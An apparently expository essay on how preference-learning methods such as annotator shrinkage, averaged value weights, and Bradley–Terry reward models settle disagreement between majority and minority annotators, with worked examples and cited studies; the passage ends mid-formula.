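A generous annotator has a high offset, and one who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. The method shrinks each annotator's slope and offset toward those of the population and leaves the reward model unchanged.

When all annotators shared one line, the typical error in predicting a held-out rating was 25.52 points. Giving each annotator a separate line lowered the error by 7.02 percent without shrinkage and by 8.58 percent, to 23.33 points, with shrinkage. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating annotators individually. The gain was smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55 percent when the method predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88 percent when it predicted ratings in a conversation it had not used. On PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts and answers were, the gain was 9.66 percent.

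Shrinkage matters most for annotators with few ratings. With about three ratings per person, the shrunk lines predicted worse than the single population line. They predicted better from five ratings onward, while the unshrunk lines needed 20 ratings to match the population line. *PEBS* therefore recommends using the population line until an annotator has given five ratings.

The method does not work everywhere. On MultiPref, where annotators choose from a few ordered options, a formula based on normal distributions predicted a gain of 18 percent, but the actual gain was 0.5 percent. In a side experiment that treated five aspects of answer quality as annotators, the method more than doubled the error with two of the language models tested.

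#### What the 28 percent shows

Compared with the single line for everybody, the shrunk lines improved predictions for 1,002 annotators (71.9 percent) and worsened them for 392 (28.1 percent). *PEBS* presents the worse predictions as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which affects the rare annotator who is truly extreme. The comparison doesn't support that explanation, because a single line for everybody already fits an extreme annotator badly, and a shrunk line moves at least part of the way toward them.

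If a developer assigned everyone in the 80/20 population the mean of 0.6, the squared error would be 0.16 for the majority and 2.56 for the minority. Shrinkage with three observations changes these to 0.20 and 0.80. Typical people do slightly worse than under full pooling because their own noisy data pull their estimates away from a mean that already suited them. Many of the 392 annotators may be of this kind. Consistent with this explanation, the improvement came mostly from a minority of annotators with atypical offsets when *PEBS* measured how well the corrected scores predicted choices between pairs of answers.

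A better way to look for people in Clemente's position is to compare each annotator's shrunk line with their own unshrunk line. The shrunk line was more accurate for 77.3 percent of annotators, and the unshrunk line did at least as well for the other 22.7 percent. Even this figure is only a rough guide, because it is based on a limited number of held-out ratings, and some of these annotators were typical people whose unshrunk line did well by chance.

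In *PEBS*, demographic records did little to identify the unusual annotators. *PEBS* compared the fitted slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation. A developer who replaced individual estimates with demographic averages would lose nearly all the information the method had captured about individuals.

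#### A different scale is not a different ranking

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence about people's values. Shrinking only the offsets, without individual slopes, achieved 7.46 of the 8.58 percent gain. Offsets improved accuracy even when the reward model's scores were shuffled so that they carried no information about the answers. Most of what the method learned was that some people give higher ratings than others, whatever they are rating.

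*PEBS* includes a proof that the method cannot change which answer ranks first, as long as every slope is positive. Suppose Clara prefers a gentle answer to a frank one, but the reward model gives the frank answer a score of 2 and the gentle one a score of 1. If her line has a slope of 10 and an offset of 30, her predicted ratings are 50 for the frank answer and 40 for the gentle one. A different offset would move both ratings equally, and a different positive slope would change the size of the gap but not which rating is higher. The frank answer would therefore still rank first for Clara.

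Only a negative slope would reverse the order, and it would do so for every pair of answers, including pairs where Clara agrees with everybody else. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 annotators had a negative slope. As the proof implies, the shrunk lines and the single line picked the preferred answer equally often, 68.34 percent of the time. The method therefore corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, but a minority that ranks the answers differently gets the same ranking as before. Recovering Clara's ranking would require a model that gives each person a separate weight on frankness, like the one Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine.

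### Remedies and their costs

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy called limited translation, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves one more than a fixed distance from the person's own data. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations of sampling error, the prediction for Clemente was .351, close to the .346 he hit. Full shrinkage can give one player an expected squared error of up to 4.60 times that of the raw average. The limit cut this worst case to 1.52 times and kept 80 percent of the expected reduction in overall error.

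Limiting the shrinkage hurts people like Munson, whose prediction dropped from .244 to .218, further from the .316 he actually hit. Across all 18 players, the raw averages had 3.01 times the total squared error of the limited estimates and 3.50 times that of full shrinkage. A looser limit did better than either, with a ratio of 3.91, and put Clemente at .334, but it also made Munson's prediction worse.

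The stricter limit would give Clara an estimate of −0.06 instead of +0.20 after a single reading of −1. It would give the same estimate to the many members of the majority whose one reading happened to be −1.

#### Heavy-tailed priors

Another approach changes the assumed distribution of people's values. With a normal prior, shrinkage moves every estimate by the same proportion of its distance from the mean, so estimates for the most unusual people move furthest. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, point out that a wider normal prior doesn't solve this, because it reduces shrinkage for typical people by the same proportion. They instead use heavy-tailed priors, which treat extreme values as more likely. With a double exponential prior, the pull toward the mean levels off as a person's data get further from it, much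 as in limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull eventually fades, so the estimate for someone with sufficiently extreme data depends almost entirely on those data.

On the baseball data, the normal prior put Clemente at .290, the double exponential at .304 and the Cauchy at .314. The Cauchy prior also reduced the mean squared error across all players by 5 percent. Two more elaborate versions reduced it by 7 percent, though one of them still put Clemente at .291. Munson's prediction again got worse, falling from .245 to .238 with the simple Cauchy prior. The data cover 18 players, one of whom Efron and Morris included because he was exceptional, so the results show that heavy tails can help but not how often they will.

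A developer might not choose such a model. Two standard methods for comparing models by their predicted accuracy on new data slightly favored the normal priors, although the differences were too small to mean much. Pericchi and Perez found it striking that the top-ranked models' prediction intervals missed Clemente's later average more often.

Heavy-tailed priors also work better for a lone exception than for members of a sizable minority. In the 80/20 population, Clara is only two standard deviations from the mean. If her three observations average −1, replacing the normal prior with a Cauchy prior that has the same center and quartiles moves her estimate only from −0.20 to about −0.27, which is still far from the two-type model's −0.70.

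#### Subgroups and mixtures

If a developer knows which group Clara belongs to, shrinking her estimate toward that group's mean solves most of the problem. In the 80/20 population, her group's mean is −1, which is her true weight. Deciding which people are relevant to her is difficult. Efron illustrates this with brain scans that compared dyslexic children with other children at 15,443 locations. Analyzing all the locations together gave 198 significant differences, while analyzing the front and back halves separately gave 281 in the front and none in the back. The dividing line was arbitrary, and Efron offers no general rule for choosing a better one.

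The *PEBS* results suggest that grouping annotators by demographics would be a poor choice. A mixture model, such as the one Puech and colleagues used, needs no group labels. In the 80/20 population with three observations per person, a mixture with the two true types has an expected squared error of about 0.11 for the majority and 0.69 for the minority. Both errors are lower than with a normal prior, which gives 0.20 and 0.80.

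Even so, the minority would do slightly better with no shrinkage, at 0.64. The mixture correctly puts four people in five in the majority, so it takes fairly strong evidence to move a minority member's estimate away from the majority's. With three observations, about 24 percent of the minority still get an estimate with the wrong sign. Someone who shares most of a group's views but rejects one may face the same problem within that group.

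#### Weights from a person's own history

Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, call the harm to unusual people a "tyranny of the majority". They propose choosing each person's ω from that person's own record, so it doesn't depend on how much other people differ. Their preferred formula takes the person's observation farthest from the group mean and compares its squared distance from the mean with the amount of noise in that person's observations. Someone who is consistently far from the mean keeps most of their own estimate, while someone whose answers vary widely has their estimate moved closer to the mean.

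Suppose two people each average −1 over two readings, and the group mean is 0.6. One person's readings are −0.9 and −1.1, and the other's are +0.6 and −2.6. The formula sets ω at 0.94 for the first person and 0.55 for the second, so their estimates are −0.91 and −0.28. Ordinary shrinkage with a common ω would give both people the same estimate.

The method needs at least two observations per person, and two observations may agree by chance. It is also slightly less accurate on average when people's true values follow a normal distribution. In simulations with a noise variance of 1, its average squared forecast error was higher than that of ordinary shrinkage by 0.019 and 0.025 in two normal populations, and lower by 0.005 and 0.027 in two populations with heavier tails. The method also did better on real data on gender discrimination at 72 large American employers, where its average squared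 error was 0.00294, compared with 0.00312 for ordinary shrinkage.

### The case for pooling

The main argument for pooling is that people with little data would often be even worse off without it. In the *PEBS* experiments, a shrunk line served an annotator with ten ratings better than the single line for everybody, but an unshrunk line would have been worse than either. Efron called relying entirely on direct evidence an "unaffordable luxury" in large analyses. With at least four people and equal, normally distributed noise, the kind of shrinkage used in the baseball study also provably has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are.

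The same problem affects whole groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examined a method that trains a separate reward model for each group and tries to serve the worst-off group. In the test, a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The smaller the minority's share of the data, the worse the method served it, because there was too little data to learn the minority's preferences. The two groups reached rough parity only when that share was about 20 percent.

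Their alternative learns from everyone which features of an answer matter, and then learns separately how much each group cares about them. It increased the win rate against the original method by up to 20 percent. This kind of pooling does not assume that the minority's values are close to the mean. Data from people who like frankness can help a model recognize frankness, and a few choices by Clara can then show that she dislikes it. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the groups share some underlying features, so the method would help less with a minority that cares about something nobody else notices.

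Pooling is hardest to justify when people with little data also hold different values from the rest of the group. *PEBS* warns that this may happen if underrepresented populations supply fewer ratings, and recommends checking the results for minority annotators separately. Standard shrinkage assumes that the amount of data on a person is unrelated to that person's values. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) argues that this assumption often fails in economic data, and that imposing it can lead to worse decisions. It proposes methods that let the expected value of a parameter depend on how precise the data are.

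Scarce data can also move the group mean. Fairall and Glinnan note that when a hierarchical model estimates the common mean, groups with noisier data are pulled toward it more strongly but influence it less. If each majority member in the 80/20 population supplies twelve observations, each minority member supplies one, and the between-person variance stays at 0.64, the estimated mean rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. After one reading of −1, Clara's estimate is then about +0.39 instead of +0.20. If each minority member, including Clara, also supplied twelve observations, the mean would return to 0.6 and her estimate would be −0.68.

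## Does averaging value weights give a minority its share of decisions?

Suppose a developer knows everyone's value weights exactly, including Clara's. If a single car or assistant has to serve all these people, the developer still has to combine the weights, and the simplest way is to take the mean. Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed this for self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident. Feffer and colleagues later calculated that such a mean settles disputes in a minority's favor less often than the minority's size would suggest.

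### One set of weights for every dilemma

Under the proposal, voters compare pairs of outcomes, and a model infers each voter's weights. The developer averages all the weight vectors, and the car uses the average to score the outcomes it faces and picks the one with the highest score. The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

A car in an emergency has a split second to decide, which is too little time to evaluate 1.3 million separate models, but the average can be computed in advance. The weights also cover dilemmas nobody has voted on, because they give a score to any combination of characters and circumstances.

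Noothigattu and colleagues also proved two guarantees about replacing the voters with a single averaged model. Different voting rules often pick different winners, but with the averaged model, the outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalizes an outcome for gaining support. Removing losing outcomes from the list also never changes the winner under some common rules, such as the Borda count, which gives an outcome a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

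Both theorems describe the averaged model, an imaginary electorate whose members differ only by random noise around the mean weights. For the 80/20 population, that electorate's mean weight on frankness is 0.6. A voting rule can treat all members of this electorate alike, but the averaging has already removed the people who dislike frankness.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on the Moral Machine data by generating 3,000 dilemmas and comparing the averaged model's choice with the outcome that won a Borda count across the individual voter models. The two matched in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2 percent measures how often averaging reproduces the majority's decision. A method that let minorities win some disputes would have scored lower.

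The paper mentions Kim and colleagues' hierarchical approach as a remedy for having so few comparisons per voter. Shrinkage would make little difference to the average, because the mean stays the same if every estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward it. Shrinkage distorts Clara's own estimate without reducing her influence on the average.

### What an honest minority wins

In their two-group model, Feffer and colleagues scale both groups' preference vectors to the same length, so that neither group gains influence by having larger weights. The angle between the vectors measures how much the groups disagree. It is 0 degrees if their priorities are identical, 90 if they are unrelated and 180 if they are exactly opposed.

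Which of two options a group prefers depends only on how the options differ. Feffer and colleagues assume that these differences point in every direction equally often. Turning a preference vector by some angle then reverses its verdict on a proportional share of pairs:

share of pairs in dispute = angle between the groups / 180°

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. Whenever it departs from the majority's verdict, it sides with the minority, so

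minority's share of disputes = angle from majority to average / angle from majority to minority

Take a 20 percent minority at 90 degrees to the majority. If the majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1), the average is (0.8, 0.2). Its angle from the majority's vector is the arctangent of 0.2/0.8, or 14 degrees, and 14/90 is about 16 percent. The same calculation at other angles gives:

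| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All pairs decided as the minority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 73% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 58% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 22% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 20 percent of disputes, and its share shrinks as disagreement grows and disputes become more common.

When value weights are averaged, a 20 percent minority wins a dispute only if the difference between its scores for the two answers is more than four times the difference between the majority's. Suppose the majority cares only about frankness and the minority only about brevity, and one answer is franker by one unit while the other is shorter. The average weights are 0.8 for frankness and 0.2 for brevity, so the franker answer wins unless the other is more than four units shorter.

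Under averaging, the minority wins the disputes in which it has the most at stake relative to the majority, a defense that a count of decisions leaves out. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which averages stakeholders' weights in the same way, notes that following the average maximizes their mean satisfaction, which is the utilitarian standard. That standard requires comparable units across people, and scaling all weight vectors to the same length assumes that everyone cares equally overall. Leaving them unscaled gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

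Even on this defense, the minority wins no decisions when the groups are exactly opposed. Any two answers differ in value by the same amount for both groups, so the larger group always wins. In the 80/20 population, for example, the mean weight of 0.6 selects the franker answer every time, just as a weight of 1 would.

### Gaining influence by misreporting

Averaging also rewards people who misreport their weights. In the example of frankness and brevity, the majority could pretend to dislike short answers slightly by reporting weights of 0.97 on frankness and −0.25 on brevity. The brevity weights then cancel, because 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. The average points in the direction of the majority's true preferences, so the minority's share of disputes falls from 16 percent to zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports.

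The minority can exaggerate too, but it can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α / (1 − α)), where α is its share of the population. For a 20 percent minority, that is 14.5 degrees. If the majority reports honestly and the groups are 60 degrees apart, the minority could raise its share of disputes from 18 to 24 percent, which is more than its share of the population.

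If both groups misreport, the outcome depends on whether their reports reach an equilibrium. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group makes a fixed report and neither could do better by changing only its own. The majority can always bring the average back to its true preferences, so it would change any report that gave it a worse outcome than that. The majority therefore wins every dispute in every such equilibrium.

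But an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180 degrees minus the minority's maximum pull. The limit is about 165 degrees for a 20 percent minority and 138 degrees for a 40 percent minority. Above the limit, at least one group can always do better by changing its report, and the model does not predict which group wins. So the result does not cover large minorities strongly opposed to the majority.

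In Feffer and colleagues' model, each group reports as a block. They argue informally that members need not collude, because each benefits from the same misreport if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. This is not very convincing for a population of 1.3 million, where one person's report hardly moves the mean and that person gains very little by working out the best lie. In a plain-language summary, Feffer lists the rational-actor model among the assumptions that may need more scrutiny. Visitors to the Moral Machine also had little reason to misreport, since the site's original purpose was to study how people judge such dilemmas.

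Misreporting is a more realistic danger in a small panel of annotators. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the trained policy. In its worst case, one annotator who strongly disagrees with the others pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody. With one existing training method, this is enough to produce a policy of almost no value to the group.

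### Medians, lotteries and a different mean

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight separately, is strategyproof for individuals, although a coordinated group can still manipulate it. Feffer and colleagues point out that it is worse than the mean for an honest minority. With two uniform groups, the middle value always belongs to the majority, so the majority wins every dispute. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, also equals the majority's vector in this case, and it is not strategyproof even for individuals.

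Random dictatorship draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. People who lie about their preferences can only hurt themselves. A 20 percent minority has a 20 percent chance of supplying the dictator. Feffer and colleagues cite the objections that this leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone else and may be unsuitable for momentous decisions. If the developer draws once and keeps the result, the minority decides either everything or nothing. Drawing again for each decision brings the minority's share of decisions close to 20 percent over time, but two identical dilemmas may then have different outcomes.

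A lottery can also miss a good compromise. Suppose each of 100 people has a favorite option that is worthless to the other 99, while everyone likes a shared second choice almost as much as their favorite. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's favorite, so it satisfies only one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof training method can do this badly in the worst case, achieving only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction with k annotators. They also propose a median-based rule that gives annotators little to gain from lying and approaches the best policy as annotators and data increase. The rule aims for high average satisfaction rather than a minority's share of decisions, and it relies on further assumptions, including that the policy can vary each feature of its outcomes independently.

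Unlike the mean, a lottery is sensitive to shrinkage. If a developer has one noisy observation of each person in the 80/20 population and draws from the shrunk estimates, only about 7 percent of draws favor gentle answers, rising to 16 percent with three observations per person. A rule that is exactly proportional in theory can therefore give a minority less than its share because of estimation errors.

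In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ordinary mean with the angular mean, the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's vectors. For an 80 percent majority and a 20 percent minority separated by an angle θ, it minimizes 0.8x² + 0.2(θ − x)², where x is its angle from the majority. This gives x = 0.2θ, so the minority wins exactly 20 percent of disputes at every angle. For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that each group agrees with at least its proportional share of the resulting decisions. This guarantee counts all pairs, including those on which everyone agrees, so it is weaker than guaranteeing a proportional share of disputes. Even the ordinary mean meets it for a 20 percent minority at 150 degrees, where the minority agrees with the decision on 22 percent of all pairs but wins only 6 percent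 of disputes.

If two groups hold exactly opposite views on frankness and care about nothing else, the angular mean is 36 degrees from the majority's vector. It puts a weight of 0.81 on frankness and 0.59 on a feature neither group cares about, such as the number of commas. The minority wins a fifth of disputes, but which ones it wins depends on that irrelevant feature.

### How far apart are real people?

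Baharav and colleagues measured the angles between weight vectors in real data. For 137 countries in the Moral Machine data, the average angle between two countries was 21 degrees and the largest was 54. For 404 participants in the kidney research, the average was 57 degrees and the largest was 147. At these average angles, a 20 percent minority would fall only slightly short of its share, winning 19.8 percent of disputes at 21 degrees and 18.3 percent at 57. The ordinary and angular means differed by at most 1.2 degrees on these data.

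These angles only roughly measure how much individuals disagree. Fitting one vector per country hides differences between people in that country, while errors in estimating individuals' weights tend to make people look further apart than they are.

Unusual people can also fare much worse than the typical shortfall suggests. The results for the kidney data imply that the ordinary mean agreed with its worst-served participant on only about 33 percent of pairs, which is worse than a coin toss. The angular mean did no better for its worst-served participant, but it still easily met its guarantee, because one person among 404 is entitled to only about a quarter of one percent of decisions. A proportional guarantee therefore gives a lone dissenter almost no protection, though it can protect a sizable group.

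To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features on which the kidney participants differed most. The ordinary mean then gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their proportional share. The angular mean gave 3.3 times their proportional share, which is still under 1 percent of decisions. A more flexible rule gave about 19 percent. It ranks ten patients at a time, and after filling each place, it reduces the influence of those who supported that choice.

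Assuming that each group is uniform can overstate or understate a minority's influence. If half of a minority's members are 45 degrees to one side of its common direction and half are 45 degrees to the other, their opposing weights partly cancel, and the group has 71 percent as much effect on the average as a united group of the same size. A divided majority loses influence in the same way, which helps a united minority.

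It matters more that the calculation assumes options differ in every direction equally often. In the example of frankness and brevity, the minority wins whenever its preferred answer is more than four units shorter for each unit of frankness lost. It would therefore win no disputes if the model's answers were never more than three units shorter per unit of frankness lost, and all of them if they were always at least five units shorter. The 16 percent is an average over an idealized range of cases, and the real share depends on which choices come up.

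### Is a share of decisions the right standard?

The case for proportional shares is strongest when the same people face a long series of decisions. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) describe a united 51 percent that wins every vote while the other 49 percent get nothing. They study rules that give a group with a common favorite in every round roughly its proportional share of the decisions. For example, if a fifth of a university department always backs candidates in one research area, at least one in five hires should come from that area.

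Chandak and colleagues tested proportional rules on models of 197 countries fitted to Moral Machine data, using 100 decisions chosen to provoke disagreement. A single model trained on equal amounts of data from every country made the same choice as a most-votes-wins rule in 84 percent of decisions, so equal representation in the training data did not produce proportional influence. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly across countries and did better for those near the bottom. However, a decision under these rules may depend on who won earlier ones, so similar cases may be treated differently. Chandak and colleagues also note that no proportional rule of this kind can be strategyproof. Researchers have also developed proportional methods for language models, including the one in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*.

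Counting decisions also treats trivial and serious disputes as equal. A minority could win its full 20 percent of decisions on matters it hardly cares about and lose every one it cares about deeply. Such a group may benefit more from the power to prevent the worst outcomes than from a fixed share of decisions.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a power of this kind. Under its basic rule, a group with 20 percent of the voters can block an option if all of them disapprove of it and agree that more than 80 percent of the options are better. Suppose an assistant's possible answers range evenly from very gentle to very frank. A 20 percent minority that dislikes frankness could block the frankest fifth. If the majority disapproves of the gentler half and blocks it, only the answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles of frankness remain, so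 the minority avoids the frankest answers but doesn't get its favorite.

Dong and colleagues tested this on hypothetical transplant recipients, using weights from the kidney research. In 37 of 60 tests, a rule that accepted every option with majority approval let through at least one that a minority was entitled to block. The blocking rule prevented this by design, but in a typical test it accepted an option that only 8 percent of people approved of. Even a large number of opponents cannot block an option unless they agree on enough better ones, and people who object for different reasons often do not.

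Their improved version compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option, rather than with the whole population. Every surviving option then has the approval of at least half the voters, and a 20 percent minority can block up to a quarter of the options. With either version, if several options survive, the developer still needs a rule for choosing among them. Always choosing the majority's favorite would protect the minority from the worst outcomes but give it no other influence.

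## How does standard preference training settle disagreement?

Developers who average value weights choose a rule for settling disagreement, but developers who use RLHF can apply one without choosing it. Fitting a single reward model to everyone's pooled and usually anonymous comparisons implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

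An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the central equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

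The proof is short. Let P(a, c) be the share of comparisons between answers a and c that a wins, and let σ be the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best fit, a small change in the score r(a) no longer improves the predictions, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. Written out, this condition makes a's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

average over rivals c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over rivals c of P(a, c)

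The right side is a's Borda score. The left side is an increasing function of r(a), and this function is the same for every answer if each answer is also compared with itself and the result counted as a tie. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

Suppose an assistant can give a frank, balanced or gentle opinion of a business plan. Sixty percent of annotators like frank best, then balanced, then gentle. The other 40 percent like balanced best, then gentle, then frank.

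| Answer | Wins against frank | Wins against balanced | Wins against gentle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gentle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced answer gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer the frank one to it. The Borda rule favors answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and in this case the minority gets its favorite.

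The rule is less favorable to answers that some people love and others reject. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have a mean value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium summary, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. With Bradley–Terry annotators, it wins only 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of the other two, but that is enough to rank it first.

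Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pattern by showing that, if annotators choose consistently, an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile positions in their individual rankings. Every ranking runs from 0 to 100 percent, so no annotator can express an enormous gap between their first and second choices.

#### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers collect several judgments of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. The theorem still holds, but the win shares are now all 0 or 100 percent, so an answer's score is the share of rivals it beats by majority, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, the frank answer beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and moves from second place to first. The 40 percent minority, whose favorite had won under the Borda rule, now gets the answer it likes least.

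#### The choice of rivals

Borda scores also depend on which answers the annotators compared. The balanced answer leads because it wins every comparison with the gentle one. If gentle answers make up less than a fifth of the sampled alternatives, the frank answer ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the mix of rival options could change a Borda ranking. They estimated how much different political groups valued each option and calculated Borda scores with different mixes of rivals. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20 percent) and the top option for 136. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. With an even mix of rivals, the Borda winner ranked only second or third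 in each political group. The 20 percent is only a rough indication for language models, because the study used survey options rather than chatbot answers and the values came from a model.

A language model may make the problem worse by producing many paraphrases of the same answer, each of which counts as a separate rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to large groups of similar answers. The developer must then decide when two answers are similar, a choice that may be controversial.

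### How a strong preference loses its force

Suppose 80 percent of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 20 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher mean value, 0.92 against 0.80, because each person in the minority has ten times as much at stake as each person in the majority.

Whether B wins in training depends on how consistently annotators choose, which is described by a parameter β. The difference in value between two answers is multiplied by β before the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a probability, so a high β means that annotators nearly always choose the answer they value more.

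| Consistency β | Majority members choosing A | Minority members choosing A | All annotators choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.01% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

With β = 1, B wins. Majority members choose their preferred option only 2.5 percentage points more than half the time, while minority members choose theirs 23 points more than half the time, so each minority member moves the total about nine times as much as each majority member. The comparisons indirectly reflect how strong people's preferences are, through how often people choose against them. With β = 10, the majority's margin rises to 23 points, but the minority's cannot exceed 50. Each minority member now has only about twice the effect of a majority member, which is too little because the majority is four times as large. The winner changes when β is about 5.

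Developers usually try to reduce annotator noise. In this population, that would remove the only trace of how much the minority cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

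They also see a possible advantage in limiting the influence of strong preferences, because catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. Disagreement also does not always distort the ranking. Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean value if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant information differ far more than opinions about most other content.

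### What one anonymous comparison per person cannot reveal

A better method of fitting the same data would not solve the problem because, as with the 80/20 population, people with identical preferences could produce the same totals. In the example with β = 10, A wins 58 percent of comparisons, just as it would if everybody valued A 0.034 above B. A would then be the better answer on average, but in the divided population B is better by 0.12. If each person makes only one anonymous choice, a developer cannot tell these two populations apart, however many people take part.

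Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when annotators choose consistently, no method can always recover the ranking of options by mean value from such data. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to noisy annotators.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the mean of everyone's value weights if each person's weights are scaled to the same total length, as Feffer and colleagues did, and the developer can ask about any combination of features. The scaling assumes that everybody cares equally overall, which supplies the information about intensity that the comparisons lack. Even then, one comparison per person is not enough to find how widely people's weights are spread around the mean.

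#### Asking each person for more

Repeating the question to the same people would distinguish the two populations. Under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues, two different comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of value weights. A single comparison also works if people report whether their preference is strong.

Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three answers. Suppose half the population likes a frank answer and a blunt one equally and dislikes a gentle one, while the other half has the opposite taste. Every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if people's opinions of the three answers were unrelated. But when people choose among all three, the gentle answer gets half the votes and the others get a quarter each, whereas each would get a third if opinions were unrelated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated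 Reward Models*, proved for a standard model with normally distributed values that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal which tastes go together and that best-of-three choices can.

Response times may help without extra answers. In psychology's drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and it reaches the threshold sooner when the preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that one timed choice from each anonymous person is enough to recover the mean preference if everyone has the same threshold.

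A test of the method used data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of weights fitted to each person separately. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the estimate with response times scored about 0.998 and the estimate without them about 0.994. The improvement is small because the ordinary fit was already close. The method also assumes a shared threshold, which is risky for paid annotation because annotators may differ in how carefully they work. Standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times.

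#### Knowing who the annotators are

If the developer knows which person or type of person made each comparison, it can estimate separate rewards and average them. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to recover the mean ranking without separate reward models. One representative of each type judges every pair, and training uses only the pairs they all agree on.

This works because the odds of unanimous agreement depend on the sum of everyone's differences in value. In a panel of four majority members and one minority member from the example, the differences in favor of A add up to 4 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.6. With β = 10, the panel is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely to agree on B as on A. But it agrees unanimously only about once in 190 tries. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard all the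 disagreements.

One test of this method used a language model and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous judgments matched the mean preference in 93.9 percent of test cases, compared with 89.6 percent for one trained in the ordinary way on anonymous judgments.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

In the example with β = 10, choosing A gives people a mean value of 0.80, while the best answer would give 0.92, which is 1.15 times as much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how large this ratio can get, and they call its worst case over all populations a method's distortion. They assume that values range from 0 to 1 and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with consistency β.

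With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

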